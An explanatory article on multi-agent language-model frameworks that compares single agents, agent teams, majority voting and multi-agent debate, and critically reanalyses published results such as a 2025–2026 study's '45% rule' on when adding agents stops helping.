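# Multi-agent language-model frameworks: debate, AutoGen, declarative agent graphs and their transfer between domains

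## What a multi-agent language-model system consists of

A multi-agent language-model system is a computer program in which two or more agents work on one task, either by exchanging messages or by producing outputs that the program combines. An agent is a language model that runs with a role prompt (instructions that define its part), a history of earlier messages and often some tools, such as web search or a code interpreter. Developers use these systems for software development, web browsing, financial analysis and office work. They usually build the systems with a framework, a software library that passes messages between agents.

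The current designs date from 2023, when several groups published similar ideas within months of one another. The first version of the CAMEL library came out on March 21. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) proposed role-playing, in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. In May, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a method in which copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Both papers drew on Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. In August, *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general framework for conversations between agents. Its appendix lists related projects, including a second debate paper, the task manager BabyAGI and the software-writing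 system MetaGPT. According to Wu, Bansal and colleagues, all of these fixed the pattern of conversation in advance, whereas AutoGen could also select the next speaker during the run.

### One agent

A language model takes in a text and returns a text, and it keeps no memory between calls. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats this lack of memory as one of the main reasons for building agents. The program around the model provides continuity by putting the role prompt at the start of every call and sending the history with it. The program also runs the tools. For example, when the model requests a search by returning a line of text in an agreed format, the program runs the search and adds the result to the history.

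Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this as a loop. At step *t* the model receives the history *h*ₜ and selects an action *α*ₜ, typically a tool call. The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the program appends the pair:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*α*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The first entry in the history, *h*₀, is the task description. If the history outgrows the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the program shortens it. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this design as "Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness)", where the harness is the software that connects the model to its memory and tools.

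Agents can share one model. Du and colleagues, for example, ran most of their debates between copies of one ChatGPT model. Such agents differ only in the text that each call receives, so it can be hard to say whether a system has one agent or two. Kim and colleagues count an agent that criticises its own draft inside a single loop as one agent, but most developers would count two if the criticism had its own role prompt and history.

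### How one agent's output becomes another's input

The *Reflection* page of Microsoft's AutoGen documentation gives a small, complete example in which a coder agent and a reviewer agent, both running on GPT-4o mini, produce a function that sums the even numbers in a list.

The program first sends the coder its role prompt and the task. The coder returns some reasoning and a block of code. The program copies only the code into a template for the reviewer, together with the problem statement and any earlier feedback, so the reviewer judges the code without seeing the coder's reasoning. The reviewer returns comments in a fixed format, with one field that must read APPROVE or REVISE. If the field reads REVISE, the program sends the coder a new input containing the role prompt, the task, the coder's first answer and the review. The first answer is marked as the model's earlier turn and the review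 as a user message, so in the model call the review looks much like a message from a person.

The log that Microsoft prints with the example lists each call's size in tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill by.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder, first draft | 101 | 88 |
| Reviewer, asks for revision | 163 | 235 |
| Coder, second draft | 421 | 119 |
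| Reviewer, approves | 420 | 153 |

The program has to send the history again, so the input for the second draft, 421 tokens, is close to the total of the first call's input and output plus the review (101 + 88 + 235 = 424). The four calls used 1,700 tokens in total, nine times the 189 used by the first call. The first draft already summed the numbers correctly, and the later calls added a check that the input is a list of integers.

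### Agents, environment, topology and orchestration policy

Kim and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω). *A* is the set of agents, and *E* is the environment in which they act, such as files, web pages or a game. *C* is the topology, meaning which agents can send messages to which. *MOC* (2026) writes the topology as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a one in row *i* and column *j* if information flows from agent *i* to agent *j*. The topology determines what information each agent receives. In *HELENA* (2026), an agent's input in each round consists of the user's query, its own memory and the messages from agents with a link to it.

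Ω is the orchestration policy. Kim and colleagues describe it as the rules that determine how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule an agent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the system stops. An orchestrator is an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents and collects their results.

A writer and a reviewer make a convenient example. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework pairs a copywriter agent, whose role prompt asks for catchy and concise slogans, with a reviewer agent, whose role prompt asks for feedback or approval. The task is a slogan for an electric car. In the four-part description:

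- *A* is the copywriter and the reviewer.
- *E* is nearly empty, since neither agent has tools and nothing outside the conversation tests a slogan.
- *C* links each agent to the other. The messages travel through an orchestrator, which copies every reply into the other agent's history.
- Ω alternates the two speakers, stops after five turns and returns the whole conversation.

In the sample run, the copywriter offers "Green Dreams, Zero Emissions", the reviewer finds it abstract and suggests "Pure Power, Zero Impact", the copywriter adopts that, and the reviewer approves. The copywriter then takes a fifth turn to give thanks and repeat the slogan, because the policy counted turns and had no rule about approval. This wasted call is a fault in Ω, so rewording the reviewer's prompt would not have removed it.

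Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration* calls this arrangement a maker-checker loop, a name that doesn't refer to any particular subject matter. A developer could replace the two role prompts and keep the same *C* and Ω to draft and check contract clauses. Replacing the prompts is easy, but determining whether the resulting clauses are any good is harder.

### The four basic topologies

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four ways of linking several:

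- In an independent system the agents work apart and send their results only to an aggregator, a last step that merges them.
- In a centralized system an orchestrator gives subtasks to worker agents, which report to it and not to one another.
- In a decentralized system every agent can send messages to every other, usually over several rounds.
- In a hybrid system an orchestrator directs the work and some workers also exchange messages directly.

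*InconLens* (2026) describes the orchestrator of a centralized system as typically breaking the request into intermediate goals, assigning them, tracking progress and deciding whether to continue, change strategy or end the run. The orchestrator in the slogan example only gives each agent its turn and copies messages between them. Microsoft calls that layout a star, with the orchestrator in the middle, but each agent sees everything the other writes, as in a decentralized system. The labels in this literature are therefore of limited use without knowing which agents read which messages.

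The topologies also differ in how many model calls they need. If each agent takes up to *k* steps, a single agent makes on the order of *k* calls and an independent team of *n* agents makes *nk*. A decentralized team with *d* rounds makes *dnk*, and a centralized team with *r* rounds makes *rnk*, plus a few for the orchestrator. With three agents, ten steps and two rounds, that is roughly ten calls for the single agent, thirty for the independent team and sixty for each of the other two. Whether the extra calls improve performance depends on the task. Kim and colleagues measured results ranging from an 80.8% relative gain over one agent to a 70% loss.

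### Wired by hand or found by search

In the examples so far, a developer wrote the role prompts and decided which agents talk to each other. Some newer systems use a search program to make some of those decisions. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. One system it covers, AFlow, assembles candidate designs from a fixed set of operations, runs them on test tasks and extends the promising ones, tracking the dollar cost of each. In another, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a model writes the code for whole new systems, and the search program tests them and archives the good ones for further improvement.

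Both produce a single design, which they use for every input. Other methods produce a design for each query. G-Designer generates its communication graph before work starts, and AgentConductor can revise its graph during a run, using execution results.

Yue and colleagues express the common aim as maximising the average of *R* − *λC*, where *R* is the quality of the result, *C* here is the cost of the run, and *λ* sets how much quality one will give up to save a unit of cost. The search can be no better than its measure of *R*, so it needs test tasks with a trustworthy score, and the winning design is shown to be best only on those tasks. Yue and colleagues warn that a design fixed in this way can be brittle when the inputs or tools change, and a hand-built design has the same weakness. They add that good role prompts can make up for a poor topology, so a developer cannot tell from a high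 score alone which part of the design produced it.

### Majority voting and the single-agent baseline

Majority voting is the cheapest way to use several answers. The program asks the same model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and returns the most frequent answer. No call sees the output of another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for questions that a model reasons through step by step. With *m* sampled answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the output is the answer *a* that maximises

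Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

which is just the count of samples that agree on *a*.

If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over three samples raises accuracy only to 64.8%. Reaching 90% takes 40 samples, according to *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025). Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The right answer still wins the vote if the other 70% of the model's answers are spread over many different wrong ones. The book also cites a result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

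It also overstates the method's reliability by listing steady improvement with more samples as one of its properties. If the model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, of roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the questions, and in one combination of model and test it scored three points below a single answer taken without random sampling. Even with voting, the models answered only 15% to 36% of questions correctly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger ones.

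Voting also requires answers that a program can judge to be equivalent, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not slogans. For open-ended work, the usual comparison is with the single-agent baseline, the score of one agent with the same model and tools on the same task.

To claim that a multi-agent system works is to claim that it outperforms one of these two baselines, the single agent or the majority vote. The choice of baseline matters because a team makes more model calls than one agent, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any teamwork, as voting shows. Comparing a team with one agent on a single attempt therefore mixes the benefit of the exchange with that of the extra computation. Du and colleagues reported both baselines. On grade-school mathematics, one agent scored 77%, a majority vote 81% and a debate among three agents 85%. Voting alone accounted for half of the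 gain, and the other half is about as large as the reported margins of error. On arithmetic, voting raised the single agent's score of 67% by only two points, while debate raised it by almost fifteen.

Even there the debate used more computation than the vote, since each agent had to answer again after reading the others. A fair test holds computation equal, but researchers differ on how to measure it. Kim and colleagues equalised the total number of steps, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for its lack of teammates. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalised thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, and left out prompts and final answers. That measure favours teams, which use many tokens on re-reading. In Microsoft's even-numbers example, 1,105 of the 1,700 tokens were input, so a count of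 thinking tokens would have excluded them.

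## Deciding whether several agents will do better than one

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, ran one of the broadest tests of this question. The first version of their study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and the April 2026 revision covers 260. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark (a set of test tasks with a scoring rule). There are five architectures: the single agent and the four topologies described above (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and range from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues tested all nine models on four benchmarks, which gives 180 configurations. They tested eight models on the other two benchmarks, which adds 80, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then.

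*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The title's claim rests on one part of the analysis, the 45% rule, which is weaker than the plain results for each benchmark.

### What the study held equal

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools, task prompts and number of steps (iterations). They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The teams still took many more turns (exchanges of reasoning and response).

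| Architecture | Turns per task | Increase over one agent | Success per token (one agent = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 |

The systems had equal reasoning tokens but evidently used different numbers of tokens in total. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the centralized teams had only a third of the success per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens presumably come from the text that agents send to each other and re-read. The settings in the appendix are also hard to reconcile with matched iterations. They allow at most 10 iterations for the single agent, 27 for a decentralized team (three agents, three rounds, three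 iterations each) and 45 for the workers of a centralized team.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies that compare teams with simpler baselines, gives a rule for interpreting results despite this imbalance. If a baseline uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, the team has no advantage over the best that can be done without communication. Showing an advantage requires a baseline with at least as many resources as the team. Because the teams in this study used more tokens, their losses are good evidence against them, but their gains could come from the extra tokens.

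The study also has no majority-vote baseline. The independent teams come closest, but their aggregator only pasted the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or counting votes. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence against sampling several answers and choosing well among them.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows in proportion to (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. I would be careful about using it to plan how many turns a team will need, because it was fitted to averages for a handful of architectures, and teams of three already ranged from 11.4 to 26.1 turns depending on which agents talked to each other. In separate runs with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

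### Gains and losses by benchmark

The table gives the single agent's average score and each team's change relative to that score, so a change of +80.8% from 34.9% means the team scored 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
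| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The average over all of these is −0.3%, but it depends almost entirely on the choice of benchmarks. It would be about −15% without Finance Agent and about +10% without PlanCraft.

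Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent crafts a diorite wall by looking up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moving the diorite into the grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting, which was the only necessary job. PlanCraft also limits the number of steps, and each craft depends on the result of the previous move, so the team used some of its limited steps on messages about a task that could not be usefully divided.

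In the Finance Agent example, which concerns a merger, the single agent searched the news and then the US regulator's database of company filings. It spent its third to seventh turns following one lead after another and didn't cover enough ground. The centralized team had three agents that could work without waiting for each other: one took the news and regulation, another the filings and the third the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

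The researchers selected these illustrations, but the explanation fits the averages, and it fits them better than difficulty does. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. The two benchmarks differ much more clearly in whether the parts of a task can proceed without one another's results.

### The 45% rule

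The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 configurations that predicts a score from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination.

Two terms of the equation produce the threshold. Let *N* stand for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and *P* for the single-agent baseline. Both are standardized, so that zero is the average in the data and one unit is a standard deviation. The two terms add up to

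0.040*N* − 0.236*PN* = *N*(0.040 − 0.236*P*).

Adding agents raises the predicted score as long as the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. Kim and colleagues convert this to a score of roughly 45%.

The first coefficient, 0.040, is not statistically significant. Its *p*-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, is 0.49, and its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exact, this interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. If the true coefficient is zero, the threshold is the average baseline, and the six single-agent scores in the table average 45.5%. The 45% figure may therefore mostly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose, and a study with easier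 tasks would probably have found a higher one.

The claim that teams help less where the single agent is already good rests on the second coefficient, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level after either of two corrections. Its uncorrected *p*-value is 0.004. This rose to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark, and to 0.084 when they instead corrected for testing 19 coefficients at once.

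They nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding and cite *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.018 after the two corrections. Those values belong to a different term, the single-agent baseline on its own, whose coefficient is positive (0.250). That term shows that teams also score well on tasks where one agent scores well, but it doesn't show that a team's advantage shrinks.

Results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also support the rule, which matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The per-model results reproduce that figure (15 out of 16) if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. But each score rests on only 20 tasks, so for a true success rate of 50% the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. The best of four such noisy scores will often beat a single one by luck, and in three of the nine cases below the threshold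 the gain was one extra task out of 20. Luck also works in the rule's favour above the threshold, because a single agent that happened to do well on its 20 tasks lands there and then looks hard to beat.

The rule is a poor guide to individual decisions when the single agent scores below 45%. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34%, and three of the four team designs did worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 32%, and the independent teams scored a third lower.

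Saturation must occur in some form, because an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks can improve by at most 20 points. Kim and colleagues also found smaller gains at a higher baseline when they tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. I think a high baseline is a reason to expect less from a team, but 45% deserves no special weight as a cutoff.

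### The other headline claims

**Coordination measures.** Kim and colleagues present measures such as message density and overlap between agents as the key to predicting performance.

An equation that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicts 36% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.360). Adding the coordination measures raises *R*² to 0.363. The full equation, with 20 parameters, reaches 0.373, a gain of 0.013 over the simplest equation, but the result varied by 0.17 from one split of the data to another. The full equation also has the worst AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compare.

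Each measure also has one fixed value per architecture. Including the number of agents, there are six variables, and five architectures don't provide enough variation to estimate a separate effect for each, so the individual coefficients mean little.

The most quoted number from the study is probably the 17.2-fold "error amplification" of independent teams, against 4.4-fold for centralized ones. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in the execution traces, as the extra work that coordination failures cause, so it does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Measured on finished tasks, the failure rates of teams were only 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. In the regression, the coefficient for error amplification is 0.014, with a *p*-value of 0.66. The measure is also odd because its highest value belongs to the only design whose agents never communicate,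 and the study records no coordination failures for that design.

A third claim is that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. The relevant coefficient, −0.096, applies to the product of efficiency and the number of tools, and its *p*-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 once the analysis accounts for the similarity of configurations within a benchmark. The negative sign also implies nearly the opposite of the claim, because single agents have the highest efficiency and the sign means that efficiency counts for less as the number of tools grows. The raw results don't support the claim either, since decentralized teams gained slightly on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while centralized teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

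The equation identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice. Each held-out configuration was a new combination, but the equation had been fitted to other models and architectures on the same benchmark. The 87% therefore does not show how well it would work on a new kind of task. When Kim and colleagues held out whole benchmarks, they found absolute scores hard to predict. For the three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best each time, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team was best in all three cases.

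The table of results remains credible, especially the large gain on Finance Agent and the large loss on PlanCraft. Both effects appear in all four team designs, and they rest on 50 and 100 tasks per configuration, respectively.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known case in favour of using several agents is the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude models, a commercial product described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent plans the work and assigns searches to subagents, which run in parallel and report back. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a team of a Claude Opus 4 lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in internal tests judged by a language model.

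That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%, which a customer would value very differently. Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the team costs nearly four times as much as the agent it replaces. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A large part of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens.

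One of Anthropic's examples suggests why a single agent might not use tokens as effectively as several agents. The task was to list the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and succeeded, while the single agent worked through them one at a time and failed. As with the merger question in Finance Agent, no part of the task depends on another. This task also involves far more material, which subagents can divide among their separate context windows.

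Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason why the context window matters. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Messages can lose information from the context, and they can't add any. An ideal single agent is thus at least as good as any team that works from its messages. The argument assumes that the agent can fit all of *C* into its window and make good use of it, which is the assumption that fails for several dozen companies' worth of web pages.

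Tran and Kiela's experiments are consistent with both parts of this. They tested questions that require several facts in sequence, with text that fits easily into one context. With a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens they were almost equal (42.6% and 42.3%). Teams did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. But when 70% of the words in the context were replaced with random ones, a chain of agents that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent.

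Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested dividing up material that one agent could have read. Five agents each saw only part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates and then debated. They chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The test used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models may share evidence better.

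Anthropic's choice of a stronger model for the lead is also open to question. Kim and colleagues tested three pairings of a strong and a weak model on BrowseComp-Plus and got scores two to five points higher with the strong model among the workers. These differences are small, so a developer would do best to try both arrangements.

### Evidence from 2026

Most of the results so far come from models of 2025. Comparisons on newer models are narrower, and few hold computation equal.

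*MECoBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks in simulated physical environments. Most did better with a second agent, but the InternVL3.5 models did worse. Weak and middling models gained most, which makes sense if strong models have less room to improve. In these environments, a second agent can presumably also share the physical work, an advantage it wouldn't have in answering questions.

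Weak models don't always gain, however. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 mini improved by 15.2% on Terminal-Bench when a small team replaced the single agent, though by only 3.0% under a different weighting of the tests. The weaker GPT-5 nano scored about the same at every team size. Perhaps a model needs a certain competence before it can follow a division of labour. In the same study, a team of GPT-5.3-Codex agents solved 71.5% of the tasks, which put it in the middle of the public ranking for systems built on that model.

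*Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (2026) compares a pair of agents with a single agent at designing numerical methods for the partial differential equations of physics. In the pair, one agent proposes methods and the other criticizes them. Out of a budget of 240 candidates, the pair got 220 to run and 193 to finish, compared with 80 and 59 for the single agent. The single agent used only one standard technique, while the pair explored others. Both received the same feedback and the same number of repair attempts, but the pair used 2.4 to 2.7 times as many planning tokens. A single agent with that many tokens, or with an instruction to try something different, might have closed part of the gap. Running the candidates takes a lot of computation, though, and in the three-dimensional problems the pair needed 25 minutes of it for each finished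 candidate, compared with 90 for the single agent.

Who designs the team seems to matter a great deal. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) compared frameworks that assemble teams automatically with a majority vote over sampled answers, on a benchmark that requires planning and long-context retrieval. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the vote. The best automatic framework added six points at 1.9 times the cost, and most gave no significant improvement. A team that experts had designed for the task scored 96.5% at about the cost of the vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the expert-designed team's gain to a difference in tools. If so, the experts' knowledge of the task may explain most of the gain, and testing a single agent with the same tools would help show whether using several agents contributed.

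Across the nine studies in that audit, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget, and did not beat them in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies are themselves sceptical audits, so these figures do not estimate how often teams fail in general. The results depend heavily on the baseline. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt by one agent, it did not beat repeated sampling.

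### A decision procedure

1. Collect about a hundred test tasks with a score that can be trusted. The standard error is then at most 5 points, against 11 for 20 tasks.
2. Run a single agent with every tool the team would have, and let it spend what the team would spend, on more turns or on several answers and a vote. If the result is good enough, stop there.
3. Read the failed runs. If the agent lacked a tool or a piece of knowledge about the task, supply that first. If it went wrong in a chain of steps that each depend on the last, a division of labour is unlikely to help. A team is worth trying if the agent ran out of context or time on parts that don't depend on one another.
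4. Start with an orchestrator and two or three workers, one part of the task for each, and make sure that the last step compares their results instead of pasting them together.
5. Score the team on the same tasks and count all tokens, including those the agents re-read. Keep it if the gain is clearly larger than the noise and worth a bill that may be three or four times as high.
6. Repeat the comparison after a change of model or a move to a new kind of task.

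## Running a debate between model instances

In a debate, every agent works on the whole question, so the team doesn't save time or context-window space as it might by dividing the task. Debate is meant to help agents catch mistakes in one another's reasoning that they would have missed in their own. The standard procedure comes from the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues, and most later designs change one part of it. AI safety researchers had earlier proposed a different use of debate, in which AI agents argue before a human judge to help people supervise powerful systems.

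### The procedure

1. The program sends the question to each agent separately. All agents get the same prompt, which asks for an explanation and a final answer in a fixed format. Copies of one model still give different answers, because the sampling is random.
2. The program pastes the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, into a new prompt for each agent. In mathematics, this prompt repeats the problem and offers the other solutions "as additional information".
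3. Each agent writes a new answer.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new answers for a set number of rounds.
5. The program returns the answer on which the agents have converged. Du and colleagues found that they almost always did converge. If they don't, Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, take a majority vote.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One of two agents immediately found the correct total, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. The other treated the number of rubies as unknown, wrote a wrong expression for the emeralds, tried some values and arrived at 225.

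In the second round, after reading the correct solution, the second agent corrected its count of rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 175 + 140 + 245 = 560. In the third round it gave the correct answer, 595, but showed no calculation and said only that it agreed with the solution it had read. It could have adopted a wrong answer in the same way.

### The results of 2023

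Du and colleagues ran their main tests with three agents and two rounds, using an early version of GPT-3.5. The table gives the scores in percent. "Reflection" means that a single agent criticized and revised its own answer.

| Task | One agent | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
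| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | | 73.8 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 63.9 | 57.7 | | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | | 45.2 |

Du and colleagues did not compare debate with voting on the three factual tasks, explaining that the individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but an MMLU answer is a single letter and a chess answer is a single square, so a program could have counted votes on both. Without a voting comparison, it is unknown how much of the gain on these tasks came from the exchange between instances.

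The biography score also misses some errors. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia, so an invented fact about something the list didn't cover didn't lower the score. In one published example, about the programmer Stephen Bourne, one agent's first draft credited him with creating Bash, which Brian Fox wrote. The other agent's draft didn't mention Bash, but after one round of debate both biographies contained the error.

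These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), debates between copies of GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97% to 99% on the same kind of grade-school problems, which leaves little room to improve.

### Stubborn agents

Du and colleagues compared two wordings of the prompt in step 2. In one, they asked the agent for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". In the other, they told it to use those opinions "as additional advice", which gives the agent's own answer more weight. With the second wording, the agents took longer to agree, but their final answers were more often correct. Du and colleagues describe the agents as rather agreeable and suggest that training on human feedback may have made them so.

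Li and colleagues observed that once all the agents give the same answer, hardly any of them change it later. This helps explain why delaying agreement is useful. Errors have to be found before the agents agree, and an agent that gives way at once leaves less time to find them.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly they prompted agents to disagree in a translation task. Some disagreement helped, but agents told to disagree on every point did worse than agents given a milder instruction.

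### How agents converge on a wrong answer

One of the failed debates that Du and colleagues published is about a concert. Courtney reports an audience of 48, and Kelly says that this overstates the true number by 20%. The first agent found the true number, 48/1.2 = 40, but the second took 20% off 48 and got 38.4.

In the next round, the first agent wrote that the other solution was incorrect. It then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4, although it had just rejected that method. The second agent rounded the result to 38, and in the third round both agents answered 38 and praised each other's care with percentages. With only two agents, no majority had pushed the first one to change its answer. In another failed debate, about a toy factory, one agent reached the correct answer of 18 in the second round but changed it to 3.6 in the third.

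With more agents, the number holding each answer also matters. Li and colleagues showed a single agent between two and five solutions to a problem and varied how many were correct. Seeing more solutions helped on easy problems, where most were correct, but on hard problems, where most were wrong, each additional solution made the agent more likely to answer incorrectly. They tested only three problems, but *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same effect from an arithmetic test. Two of three agents started with the wrong answer, 117, and one with the correct answer, 124, and the ordinary debate never overturned the majority.

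Copies of one model may also all start with the same mistake, so no agent offers a different answer. Agreement at the end of a debate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent answers, because the agents have read each other's work. Du and colleagues found that agents confidently affirmed wrong answers once they had converged on them.

Debate can also produce a correct answer that no agent had at the start. In one problem, a 20-minute restart interrupts a 100-minute download 40% of the way through, and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After receiving Bard's wrong solution, ChatGPT correctly added 40, 20 and 100 to get 160.

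### Opposed roles and a judge

A simple way to prevent early agreement is to assign the agents opposite sides. In Liang and colleagues' design, one debater takes the affirmative side and the other has instructions to disagree with it. A third agent, the judge, reads the exchange after each round and decides whether it has produced a solution. If it hasn't after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the whole debate. The design targets what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on a wrong answer tends to keep defending it when it reflects on its own work.

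One test of debate used 200 arithmetic questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a circle that rolls once around a circle with three times its radius makes four turns, although three seems obvious. GPT-3.5 answered 26.0% correctly on its own, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate.

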